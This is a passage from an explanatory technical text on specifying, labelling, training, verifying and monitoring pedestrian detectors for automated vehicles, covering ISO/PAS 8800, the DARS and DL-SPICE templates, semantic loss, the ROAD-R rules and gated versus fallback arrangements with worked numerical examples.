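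A profile can also be unfair to small groups. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair and the detector misses 10 per cent of them, ten times the daytime rate. With a harm weight of 1, these misses add only 0.0001 to the total risk of 0.029, about 0.3 per cent, so the profile gives developers almost no reason to collect more images of wheelchair users. A team can prevent this by setting a maximum miss rate for every group, however small.

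## How are these requirements written down and checked in practice?

A carmaker often buys its pedestrian detector from a supplier, which may pay another company to label the images. All three need the requirements in a form they can each check, and several templates now exist for this purpose. Teams that use them write down far more about their data than ISO 26262 required, but many of the published checks only count images and labels, which doesn't show that the data suit the task.

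### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a format that needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard.

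Engineers who follow it define the input space (the inputs the component must handle) and derive AI safety requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements. They then derive data set requirements from both. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the chip company Qualcomm, maps each AI safety requirement and each aspect of the ODD to a requirement on the data. For example, if the ODD includes night and the detector must find pedestrians within 40 metres, the data must include pedestrians at night at distances up to 40 metres.

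The data set then goes through its own V model, from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks whether the data meet the written requirements, and validation checks whether they suit their intended use. The railway images without fog that Sahu and Carlan examined could pass verification but fail validation.

ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends a safety analysis of the data set's requirements, design and implementation. In a HAZOP of the data, analysts can combine the guide word "no" with "pedestrians at night" to identify a possible gap. Fault tree analysis traces an accident back to causes such as too few examples of pedestrians, while failure mode and effects analysis starts with faults such as labelling errors and works out their consequences.

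Abbaspour and colleagues treat "input space" as another name for the ODD. This definition is too narrow because a dirty lens or a wrong exposure setting changes the detector's input even when the road, weather and traffic stay the same. ISO's 2024 draft lists refining the input space definition as a separate task, alongside deriving the safety requirements and choosing metrics and thresholds.

The 2024 edition was still current on 7 October 2026. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it, abandoned plans for further parts in the PAS format, and began work on a full International Standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts are to refine these requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. Parts 1 and 2 entered the work programme on 7 October 2026, so a finished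 standard is probably years away. Work on a technical report, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the 2024 edition to a learned object detector as a worked example.

### Nine properties of a data set

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine safety properties for data sets. Abbaspour and colleagues turned them into a checklist of evidence, then searched for that evidence in the publications on three well-known driving data sets: KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset.

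| Property | Evidence | KITTI | nuScenes and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or a measured label error | Partial | Partial |
| Completeness | Coverage targets, or checks for missing metadata | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Data correspond to the real thing they are meant to show | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data, or a search for overlaps | Partial | None |
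| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Explicit | Explicit |
| Representativeness | Comparison of the data's distribution with the ODD | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality | Plans for ageing data, drift and new versions | None | Partial |
| Traceability | Records that let others reconstruct how the data were used | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective evaluation procedures | Explicit | Explicit |

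The four properties with explicit evidence mostly concern calibration and record-keeping. The evidence is weakest for the properties that a coverage requirement depends on, partly because researchers built these datasets to compare algorithms and had no particular vehicle's ODD to cover. The audit also assessed publications, so a dataset may have a property even if the audit found no evidence of it.

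Under ISO/PAS 8800, a complete data set covers the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data, and has all its metadata filled in. Independence means that no information leaks between data sets, for instance from training data to test data. A team can easily cause leakage by accident. Suppose a pedestrian stays in view for eight seconds of video at ten frames a second, and the team randomly assigns 80 per cent of frames to training and the rest to testing. About 64 of the pedestrian's 80 frames go into training and 16 into testing, so the test mostly measures whether the detector recognises someone it has already seen. The team can prevent this by splitting the data by place and day. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of online mapping, in which networks map the road as the vehicle drives. The researchers found that nuScenes and another collection,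 Argoverse 2, revisit the same places across training and test data. When they separated the places, measured performance fell significantly.

### From a braking requirement to the images

Teams using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, start with a safety requirement for the whole system and use it to derive performance and robustness requirements for the learned component. From these they derive data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

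Borg and colleagues published a full AMLAS example for SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator of emergency braking for pedestrians. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network then determines from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The performance requirements limit how often the network may miss people within a given distance. Under the robustness requirements, the network must perform this well whatever a person's pose, size or appearance, and under the data requirements, the images must include that variety.

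The "if and only if" in the braking requirement fixes the right action in every situation, but the specification is still incomplete because it depends on what counts as a "pedestrian". SMIRK runs only in a simulator, which supplies exact positions and correct labels. This makes each requirement easy to test, but passing a test shows little about how the network would perform with real pedestrians and lighting.

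*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* takes the chain one step further, to the instructions for the people who label the images. Its example, which draws on a published safety case for pedestrian emergency braking, concerns a carmaker, a supplier and a labelling company. They begin with an "annotation negotiation card" that records what they have agreed about the system's goals, the operating conditions, legal limits, tools and classes, quality checks, and control of changes. The card in the example includes these agreements:

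- **System:** Emergency braking must work in dense city traffic with reflections and partly hidden people.
- **Performance:** Missing any road user closer than 50 metres counts as a safety failure.
- **Data:** At least 10 per cent of road users are in wheelchairs, 15 per cent are on e-scooters and 5 per cent are children. At least 5 per cent are more than half hidden.
- **Labels:** The labels must include more than 99 per cent of road users. More than 95 per cent must be right about who is a pedestrian and who is a rider.

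The team then writes rules for the labellers. Each rule includes a trigger, a context, an action, a reason and a test, and links back to the card. For instance, labellers must ignore a figure reflected in a shop window if no physical person stands in that place, because such reflections can make the car brake unnecessarily. An auditor checks the rule on random samples.

The card settles by agreement several questions that rules about the concept left open. A pedestrian is "any live person on foot", which excludes mannequins and statues. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and someone riding one is a rider. Because the supplier groups people by how they move, a wheelchair user counts as a rider with an extra label, contrary to the usage Barzamini and colleagues found. These definitions fix a meaning of "pedestrian" for one data set, which is enough for two labellers to agree, though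 they don't establish the word's true meaning.

One agreement also conflicts with coverage. To protect privacy, labellers must flag sensitive scenes such as accidents and exclude them from the data set. This rule could remove the few real examples of a person lying in the road after a crash, a rare case that the detector needs to be trained on.

### When does a half-hidden person count?

Labels determine which outputs count as correct in both training and testing, so a labelling rule is part of the specification even if nobody describes it that way. Suppose a van hides the lower half of a pedestrian. One labeller draws a box around the visible upper body, and another draws it around the whole body, estimating where the feet are. The first box covers half the area of the second. A detector that perfectly reproduced the first labeller's box would overlap the second labeller's box by only 50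 per cent.

The DARS rule requires the full box, down to the estimated position of the feet on the ground, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point of contact. The effect on distance can be large. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a common estimate is

distance = (1.5 m × 1,000 pixels) / pixels from the horizon down to the feet

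The feet of a person 20 metres away are 75 pixels below the horizon. If the person is 1.80 metres tall and the box ends at the waist, its lower edge is only 30 pixels below the horizon, and the software places the person 50 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier example needs 23 metres to stop, so a planner that relied on this estimate would treat a dangerous situation as safe. The full-body rule requires labellers to guess, but a small error, such as placing the feet five pixels too high, only raises the estimate to 21.4 metres.

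The team must also decide how much of a person has to be visible before a miss counts as an error. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them more than 70 per cent hidden. The detector finds 882 of the other 900 but only 30 of the 100. Recall is 91.2 per cent if the heavily hidden people count and 98 per cent if they don't, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing the labelling rule.

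### What a label audit can show

Labellers can still miss up to one road user in a hundred under the card's figure of 99 per cent. In training, each unlabelled person trains the detector to treat similar people as background. In testing, detecting an unlabelled person counts as a false alarm.

The audit is also weak at this level of accuracy. The quality team inspects 100 of the 1,000 frames that the labelling company delivers each week. If those 100 frames show 300 road users, the batch passes when the labels miss at most two of them. If labellers miss 2 per cent of road users, twice the limit, the batch still passes about 6 per cent of the time, even if inspectors catch every missed label and the errors are independent. Inspectors are also most likely to overlook the people whom labellers missed because they were hard to see.

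The DARS researchers evaluated their templates against a list, compiled in earlier research, of 18 types of labelling error with 44 root causes. They judged that the card would address 29 of the causes and the template for individual rules would address 18, with some overlap. Together, the templates address at least one cause of every type of error, but they do not address some causes, such as tired labellers. The researchers took this as a sign that many errors come from poor agreement between companies rather than careless work. That is plausible, but they were judging their own templates and acknowledge the risk of bias. They did not measure whether labellers who follow the templates make fewer errors.

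### Tests that pass the wrong data

Abbaspour and colleagues show how a team could test data set requirements with methods from conventional software testing. Their examples also show that a precise requirement may guarantee little.

One data requirement is for at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. Reviewers check that the requirement is clear and feasible, and that it traces back to an AI safety requirement. But at ten frames a second, 2,200 frames are less than four minutes of driving, so a drive down a single street would satisfy it.

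Another requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated. The test is

pass ⇔ (total images ≥ 10,000) and (annotated images = total images)

Seven invented test cases illustrate the requirement for 10,000 annotated images. A set of 11,000 images passes if all are annotated and fails if only 9,500 are. This check would catch mistakes such as an unlabelled batch of images, but it would also pass 10,000 copies of one picture or 10,000 images with wrong labels. The framework has reviewers confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but it includes no calculation to support the number.

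A third requirement is that the data set must include pedestrians who are no more than 70 per cent hidden. In the published tests, samples at 69.8, 69.9 and 70.0 per cent pass, and those at 70.1 and 70.2 per cent fail. In a pedestrian's box of 40 by 95 pixels, a tenth of a percentage point is about four pixels, which is finer than most labellers can judge. The larger problem is that the requirement sets only an upper limit, so a data set in which everyone is in full view passes and an image of a child mostly hidden behind a parked car fails. The DARS card is better here because it sets a minimum share of heavily hidden people.

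For conditions that the requirements omit, the framework adds "error guessing", in which experts draw on experience to propose likely failures, such as the software mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Engineers would simulate such scenes and add them to the test data. Abbaspour and colleagues expect this to provide objective evidence that the system is safe in extreme conditions, but they don't report testing a detector on such scenes.

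### What a supplier must tell the carmaker

*DL-SPICE* (2023) gives guidelines for specifying learned components in the contract between a carmaker and its supplier. Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay wrote it for USCAR, a joint research organisation of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, whose members were finding learned components hard to validate and accept. Its template has eleven sections, from the component's name to monitoring after release, and covers the network and its training as well as the data.

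Several fields can hold partial specifications. The supplier states the assumptions made about the size, colour, type and shape of objects in the component's input. It lists "noise factors", such as sun flare, shadows, foliage and snow, and measures their effect on the output. It is also encouraged to list negative examples that could fool the component, such as banners with pictures of people. The two companies agree on coverage for training, validation and test data, and the carmaker may supply a test set with the expected outputs.

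The template includes a sample specification for a vehicle detector. The detector must detect and classify cars and lorries up to 100 metres away, on highways and local roads, in all weather, provided that the light is at least 0.1 lux, motion blur is less than 20 pixels, defocus blur is less than 10 pixels, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is at least 30 decibels. The specification gives a precondition and a postcondition in ordinary language, and it is short enough for anyone on the project to read.

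The numerical limits still need work, however. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide at 100 metres is only 18 pixels wide, so the permitted motion blur could smear it across more than its own width. PSNR compares an image with a clean version of itself, and a value of 30 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 8 out of 255 grey levels. A moving car has no clean version, so it could only estimate the value. "All weather" also conflicts with the limits on image quality if heavy snow pushes images below them. The supplier could then argue that a missed detection in the snow falls outside the specification, while the carmaker could argue that it falls inside.

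The following table shows which kinds of partial specification each document has room for.

| | Abbaspour and colleagues | Li and colleagues | DARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | ODD and input space | ODD, sensor limits, assumed properties of objects | Operating context; labellers flag images outside it |
| Conditions on the output | In the AI safety requirements, from which the data requirements follow | Expected outputs and performance targets | Goals for detection and classification |
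| Rules about the concept | No separate place | Negative examples, assumed shapes and sizes | Class definitions and rules for edge cases |
| Changes that must not matter | Disturbances, as part of completeness | Noise factors with measured effects | No separate place |
| Coverage | Completeness and representativeness | Agreed between the companies | Minimum shares |
| Ranking by harm | Safety-critical scenarios, without weights | Safety criticality of the whole function | Critical goals, without weights |
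| Labelling rules | Accuracy and quality checks | Format, process and quality checks | One rule for each kind of case |

No document has a field for ranking inputs by risk, so a team would have to add its own. DL-SPICE comes closest to requiring invariance, but it requires only the size of an effect and doesn't set an acceptable limit. It also requires the data to contain enough examples of every condition in which the component is expected to perform well, while poor results may be acceptable in other conditions. A supplier can therefore close a gap by collecting more data or, more cheaply, by lowering the expected performance.

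Li and colleagues kept the guidelines light because the technology was immature and further standards were expected. A companion document applies the template to a hypothetical component, so neither document shows whether the template helps carmakers reject more bad components and fewer good ones.

### What engineers manage to write

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included product owners, safety and test engineers, data scientists and a requirements engineer. The researchers recruited them through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry elsewhere. The interviews also predate ISO/PAS 8800.

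These engineers could write top-level requirements. One gave the example of a limit of one collision with an object per billion hours, which engineers then divide among the parts of the system. They could also describe the ODD, collect scenarios, and estimate roughly how accurate a function must be. A participant who worked on image quality could set measurable limits on sharpness, but found that the performance of a learned component had no simple relationship to those limits.

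Requirements became harder to specify the closer they came to the data. Nine in ten participants discussed how to break requirements down. Someone who knows how accurate a braking function must be still doesn't know how precisely labellers must draw their boxes, because that depends on how the software uses the boxes. The requirement therefore passes through several teams, and one participant warned that things easily get lost on the way. Another considered it "impossible" to work down the V model in the usual way, from high-level to detailed requirements, for an autonomous vehicle. That participant's team starts with rough requirements and refines them through road tests.

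Coverage was hard to define as well as to achieve. One participant was unsure whether to divide up the possible scenes with children by the size of the bounding box or by the surroundings, and asked, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" Precise requirements were sometimes impossible to meet, because clients specified exactly how accurate the labels had to be but sent images that nobody could have labelled that accurately.

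Only seven of the 19 raised traceability, but their accounts suggest a problem that better documents alone will not solve. A record can link a safety goal to a scenario, a data set and a model version. When the car performs badly, engineers can follow these links and still not find the cause, because components that work as intended on their own may behave strangely in combination. Abbaspour and colleagues rely on traceability to connect safety requirements with data, but such links show only which requirement a set of images was meant to serve, not whether the images made the detector better at meeting it.

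Later research by the Gothenburg group behind DARS found similar problems among people who commission and produce labels. These practitioners often had unclear class definitions and tended to update their guidelines only after something had gone wrong. They recommended multi-stage reviews and version control for the guidelines. Version control also matters for testing, because a new rule about labelling half-hidden people can change a detector's measured error rate even when the detector stays the same.

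## How can a partial specification be used in training, verification and operation?

A team can use its written rules for more than testing the finished detector. Salay and Czarnecki name five points at which a partial specification can improve safety: preparing the data, choosing the type of model, training it, verifying it, and checking its output during operation. The effect ranges from a slight influence during training to a mathematical guarantee, but the rules that engineers can guarantee do little to ensure that the detector finds every pedestrian.

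### Checking labels and making new images

Before training, software can compare every label with the rules. If a box labelled "pedestrian" encloses something 3.5 metres tall, then the label is wrong, the height estimate is wrong, or the rule has an exception. A person can look at the image to find out which. This takes little work because people review only the labels that contradict a rule.

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) added logical rules to 22 labelled driving videos of about eight minutes each. They kept only the rules that every existing label obeyed. The rule "Nothing moves both towards the car and away from it" exposed some wrong labels, but the team dropped the rule instead of correcting them, partly to stay compatible with earlier work on the same videos. A developer who wants a safe detector should keep the rule and correct the labels. The researchers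 consider the effort of writing the rules negligible compared with labelling the videos.

Developers can also use rules to generate new data. Under an invariance, a changed image keeps its label, so adding snow to 10,000 labelled street scenes with software yields 10,000 more labelled scenes. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest synthesising positive examples that meet a sufficient condition and negative examples that violate a necessary one. For the height limit, the negative examples would be things like buses and houses, from which a network would learn little.

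*RBT4DNN* (2025) starts from requirements in structured English, such as one that applies when a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The method links these terms to training images, fine-tunes a text-to-image model on those images, and generates test images meant to meet the precondition. Nobody has to define "vehicle" in pixels, but the definition then depends on what the image model has learned, so someone has to check that the generated images meet the precondition.

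Generated images reproduce the generator's mistakes. If artificial snow completely hides the pedestrian in 2 per cent of 10,000 images, the set contains 200 labels for people nobody can see, and training rewards the network for reporting pedestrians in blank snow. If the team uses the same generator for its test images, a good result may only show that the network has learned that generator's style of snow. Salay and Czarnecki add that generation can produce only cases similar enough to known ones for the label to remain valid.

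### Networks with a symmetry built in

A network's architecture can guarantee that some rules hold, whatever the network learns. Salay and Czarnecki regard this as the most effective way to ensure that a rule holds. They recommend that teams choose a type of model that supports the partial specification in this way, unless that conflicts with choosing the most interpretable model that can do the job.

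The standard example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. For a single row of pixels, the filter's output at position i is

y(i) = Σ w(k) · x(i + k)

where x is the brightness of each pixel, w(k) are the filter's weights, and the sum runs over the width of the filter. If the image shifts by a pixels, so that x′(i) = x(i − a), the new output is

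y′(i) = Σ w(k) · x(i − a + k) = y(i − a)

When the input image shifts, the network's output shifts by exactly the same amount. This equivariance holds for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that the network recognises people. The designer can make a yes/no classifier invariant to shifts by taking the largest response anywhere in the image as the result.

Padding is one of two common features of these networks that break the guarantee. At the edge of the image, the filter extends beyond the available pixels, and the network usually fills the gap with zeros. Responses near the edge therefore depend on their distance from it. With filters three pixels wide, this effect reaches one pixel further inwards with each layer. This exception is desirable, because no useful detector could be exactly invariant without limits.

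Pooling causes trouble everywhere in the image. A common form keeps the larger value of each neighbouring pair and so halves the resolution:

| Row of responses | After pooling |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 0 |
| The same row shifted by one: 0, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| The same row shifted by two: 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 0 | 0, 3, 4 |

Shifting the input by two moves the pooled output by one place, as it should, but shifting it by one makes the response of 3 disappear. Away from the edges, a network that halves the resolution five times is exactly equivariant only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. If a pedestrian moves 10 pixels to the side, the network's output is not guaranteed to shift correctly, so engineers still have to test small shifts.

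Group-equivariant networks, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, extend the idea to other symmetries. The network covers quarter turns by applying each filter in four orientations. When the image turns by 90 degrees, the responses turn with it and move between the four sets of outputs. The guarantee is exact because a quarter turn maps a square pixel grid onto itself. After a turn of 10 degrees, software has to estimate brightness between the original pixels, so the guarantee is only approximate.

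Symmetry under quarter turns matters more for satellite images than for driving, because a car's camera seldom rotates that far relative to the street. Mirror symmetry would suit a pedestrian detector better. The method doesn't apply to snow or darkness, because a symmetry in this sense must be reversible, and the parts of an image they hide can't be recovered. Most of the changes that endanger pedestrians can't be handled by choosing an architecture.

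### A penalty for breaking a rule

Rules about labels can also enter the loss function. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive a penalty from the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a rule:

semantic loss = −log Σ P(c)

where the sum runs over all combinations c of outputs that the rule allows, and P(c) is the probability of that combination if each output is drawn independently.

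Take the rule that a person in traffic is either a pedestrian or a rider, but not both. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 and "rider" 0.6.

| Pedestrian | Rider | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | No |

The probabilities of the allowed combinations add up to 0.44, so the loss is 0.82, using natural logarithms. A small reduction in the "rider" probability lowers the loss three times as much as an equal reduction in the "pedestrian" probability, so training mainly changes the probability of the less certain label. If one probability is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the loss is only 0.20. It is the same whichever label has the higher probability, because the rule does not specify which label is correct.

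Developers multiply this penalty by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss. This discourages violations but does not rule them out. In the table, both labels score above 0.5, so a detector with that threshold would report a pedestrian who is also a rider. The penalty for this is 0.82, which a better fit to the labels elsewhere may outweigh. The penalty applies only during training, so it cannot correct violations on new images afterward.

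Xu and colleagues tested the loss on small pictures, using the rule that each belongs to exactly one class. The rule needs no labels, so the network could also learn from unlabelled images. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the loss raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. With all the digits labelled, accuracy was 99.3 per cent without the loss and 99.4 per cent with it. For pictures of clothing, the loss raised accuracy from 69.5 to 86.7 per cent with 100 labels, and the advantage again vanished when every picture was labelled. With 100 labelled digits, a simpler penalty on uncertain outputs reached 96.3 per cent, so most of the gain there may come from pushing the network towards confident outputs. For driving, these results suggest that such rules help most where labels are scarce.

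### ROAD-R and the rules that trained models break

ROAD-R provides a test on traffic videos, in which each box can have any of 41 labels for who is there, what they are doing and where they are. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 requirements, of which 214 state that two labels cannot both apply, such as a red and a green traffic light. Others link labels, for instance "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The researchers left out rules that people break in real traffic, such as the rule that pedestrians should use crossings.

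The rules are a strong partial specification in that they allow only 4,985,868 of about 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, or roughly one in 440,000. But they relate labels only to each other, not to the image, so a model that gave every box the same permitted combination would comply perfectly.

Six trained models violated at least one requirement in more than 90 per cent of their predictions, at every threshold the researchers used for accepting a label. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because many of the violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions. A box with no label above the threshold breaks two rules, one requiring a label for who or what is in the box and one requiring a location, and the models broke about two rules per prediction on average. However, all six models also produced contradictions, labelling some traffic lights as both red and green.

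The researchers then tried adding the rules to the loss, correcting the outputs afterwards, and doing both. Their loss used fuzzy logic, in which a rule can be partly true. Xu and colleagues object that a fuzzy penalty can depend on how the rule is written. For example, if "and" means multiplication, a value of 0.8 for "pedestrian" becomes 0.64 for "pedestrian and pedestrian". Semantic loss gives equivalent rules the same penalty.

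To correct an output, a solver searches for the permitted combination of labels with the lowest total penalty for changing the original. The search can be very slow in principle but took about a millisecond here. The table gives the results for RCGRU, one of the six models. The score is mean average precision in per cent, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

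| Version of the model | Score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Rules in the loss | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Corrected, changing as few labels as possible | 30.56 | None |
| Corrected, preferring to change unreliable labels | 30.78 | None |
| Rules in the loss and corrected | 31.81 | None |

The loss produced almost all of the gain in accuracy, and the correction produced all of the compliance. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. The best version of each beat the original by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. These gains are small, and the published figures favour the new versions because they are the best of several settings.

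A corrected output obeys the rules but can still be wrong. Suppose a box contains a pedestrian who is crossing, and the model labels it "car" and "crossing". The smallest correction deletes "crossing", because replacing "car" with "pedestrian" would take two changes. This removes the only correct label, and checking the output against the rules no longer reveals an error. Changing as few labels as possible lowered the score of every model, so a team that corrects outputs should at least take each label's reliability into account.

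### Outputs that cannot break the rule

Later work has developed both approaches. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also uses fuzzy penalties on ROAD-R. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes MOD-CL, which extends an object detector to predict several labels per box and adds logical requirements to its loss.

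*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a final layer that gives forbidden combinations a probability of exactly zero and rescales the rest. In the pedestrian and rider example, the layer deletes the two forbidden rows and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.44. "Pedestrian only" then has a probability of 0.73 and "rider only" 0.27. The layer is also used during training, so the network learns with the rule applied.

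This makes a mistake in the rules serious, because the detector can never output a combination that they wrongly forbid, however clear the image. For example, if a necessary condition for being a person excluded people on horseback, the detector could never label a rider as a person. With semantic loss, the same mistake would only bias the network.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested whether language models can write the rules from a description in English. The largest model in this comparison, gpt-oss-120b, produced usable rules for all 18 tasks. On ROAD-R, its rules allowed about 3 per cent more combinations than the experts' rules, and the F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, was 0.22, compared with 0.31 for the experts' rules. This was among the largest drops for this model, but the rules may not be the cause, because on a task with small photographs the score fell by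 0.08 even though the model's rules were equivalent to the experts'. Two smaller language models failed to produce a working system for ROAD-R. The researchers intend such tools to support experts, who can read and correct the rules.

### What a proof about a network covers

A property checker takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that no input in the set violates the condition. The usual set contains every image that differs from a given photograph x by at most ε in each pixel:

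for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i: F(x′) = F(x)

Testing can't establish this kind of statement, because the statement covers infinitely many inputs. But it applies only to inputs close to one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

Exact checkers translate the network into a logical or numerical problem and search for a counterexample. In the worst case, search time grows exponentially with network size. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such tool, Marabou, took 314 seconds per image on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

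Approximate checkers are faster because they calculate ranges. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the checker works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on the pixel's value and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges alone give −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer until the checker can no longer prove properties that are true.

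Manginas and colleagues applied this method to 240 by 320 pixel images from ROAD-R. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars stopped ahead, and another output a decision to brake or accelerate. The rule required braking for a red light or a car in front. They counted the rule as proven for an image if the probability of obeying it stayed above one half under every permitted change to that image.

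| Largest change to each pixel (ε) | Share of test images proven |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each proof took only about 0.09 seconds, but the results are limited by how small the changes are. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step in an ordinary image with 256 levels is 0.0039. Even the largest change in the table is about a quarter of a step, too small to alter any pixel in the stored photograph. The zero in the last row means that the checker could not rule out failures there, though the networks may not actually fail. The researchers expect that training networks to be easy to verify would increase the range substantially.

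The property is also weaker than it seems, because proving it shows only that the two networks agree. It requires braking only when the first network reports a reason to brake, so it still holds if the first network misses the red light and the second accelerates.

### Why snow is harder than noise

Small changes to an image are easy to specify by giving each pixel a lower and an upper limit. "All images with snow" can't be specified this way, because a flake can turn any pixel white. Limits wide enough to admit snow would also admit a completely white image, and no useful detector could pass verification. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks whether the small changes usually considered can occur in practice, and how to handle large pixel changes that don't alter the meaning of the scene.

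His answer is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. Let s be a list of scene properties, such as the positions of cars and the density of snow, and R a renderer that turns the list into an image. The requirement becomes

if s ≈ s′, then F(R(s)) ≈ F(R(s′))

A few numbers can now describe a snowfall. In one experiment, researchers used a renderer of this kind to search for changes to street scenes that would mislead a detector. Such a search can find counterexamples but doesn't prove that none remain. Even a proof would apply only to snow that the renderer can draw.

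Seshia also recommends starting with the whole car, for which engineers can write exact requirements, such as "the distance to every other object always stays above a minimum." Engineers first replace the network with a simple stand-in to find the situations where an error would break the requirement, then search for images that cause errors in those situations. In his example of emergency braking, one misclassified image was of no concern, while another was a real hazard. This approach doesn't require engineers to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but it depends on a model of the car and its surroundings.

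Current tools are therefore far from proving anything useful about a production detector. A 1920 by 1080 colour image has 27 times as many values as the images in the driving experiment, and detectors commonly have dozens of layers, while the networks in that experiment had six. Proofs are more realistic for small networks with few inputs and for the conventional software around a detector.

### Monitors that check the output

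Rules in a partial specification can be checked while the car drives, even if nobody can prove in advance that they will hold. Salay and Czarnecki describe a monitor that compares each output with the partial specification and treats a disagreement as a fault. It works alongside monitors that check the assumptions about light and weather. In the strictest version, an alarm disables the function and brings the car to a safe state.

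How the car should react to an alarm depends on how often the alarm is wrong. At ten frames a second, a monitor that raises one false alarm per 10,000 frames does so about every 17 minutes, and few passengers would accept a car that stopped that often. A team can make the car react only after several alarms in a row, or slow down instead of stopping, but both options give a real error more time to cause harm.

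A monitor could, for example, raise an alarm when an object vanishes from a video and reappears a moment later, when three bounding boxes overlap heavily, or when camera and lidar detections disagree. Such checks may catch errors the network makes with high confidence, which a monitor based on the network's own confidence would miss.

Suppose a detector makes 2,000 errors and the monitor raises 100 alarms, 88 of them justified. The monitor has a precision of 88 per cent but catches only 4.4 per cent of the errors. High precision makes a monitor tolerable to use, but a safety argument must also include the share of dangerous errors that the monitor catches.

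### The height rule in two arrangements

A rule can help determine the output as well as raise an alarm. In the gated arrangement, the rule is applied first. If it settles the case, its answer is final; otherwise, the network decides. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that the network might then be trained only on the cases the rule doesn't settle.

In the fallback arrangement, the car relies on the network unless the network's confidence is low, in which case a conservative rule takes over. For example, if the network is unsure about an object shorter than the limit of 8 feet (2.44 metres), the car treats it as a pedestrian. The idea is adapted from control engineering, where a simple, proven controller stands by to replace a sophisticated one.

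The following invented cases show how the two differ. The network gives each object a probability of being a pedestrian and normally outputs "yes" when that probability is above 0.5. In the fallback arrangement, the height rule replaces the network's output when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Object | Estimated height | Network | Gated | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statue of a man | 3.00 m | 0.90 | No (correct) | Yes (false alarm) |
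| Litter bin | 1.10 m | 0.40 | No (correct) | Yes (false alarm) |
| Person whose distance the software overestimates | 2.47 m | 0.90 | No (miss) | Yes (correct) |
| Person half hidden by a van | 1.70 m | 0.40 | No (miss) | Yes (correct) |
| Person in a dark coat | 1.75 m | 0.05 | No (miss) | No (miss) |

The gate removes the statue, which the network would have reported. It also removes a real person 1.90 metres tall whom the network had recognised, because an error in distance pushed the estimated height over the limit. Salay and Czarnecki justify the gate by saying that a partial specification is guaranteed to be reliable where it applies. The height limit doesn't meet that standard, because it has exceptions and the car can only estimate height. A gate that can rule people out should therefore use a much higher limit, or the rule should only flag the object.

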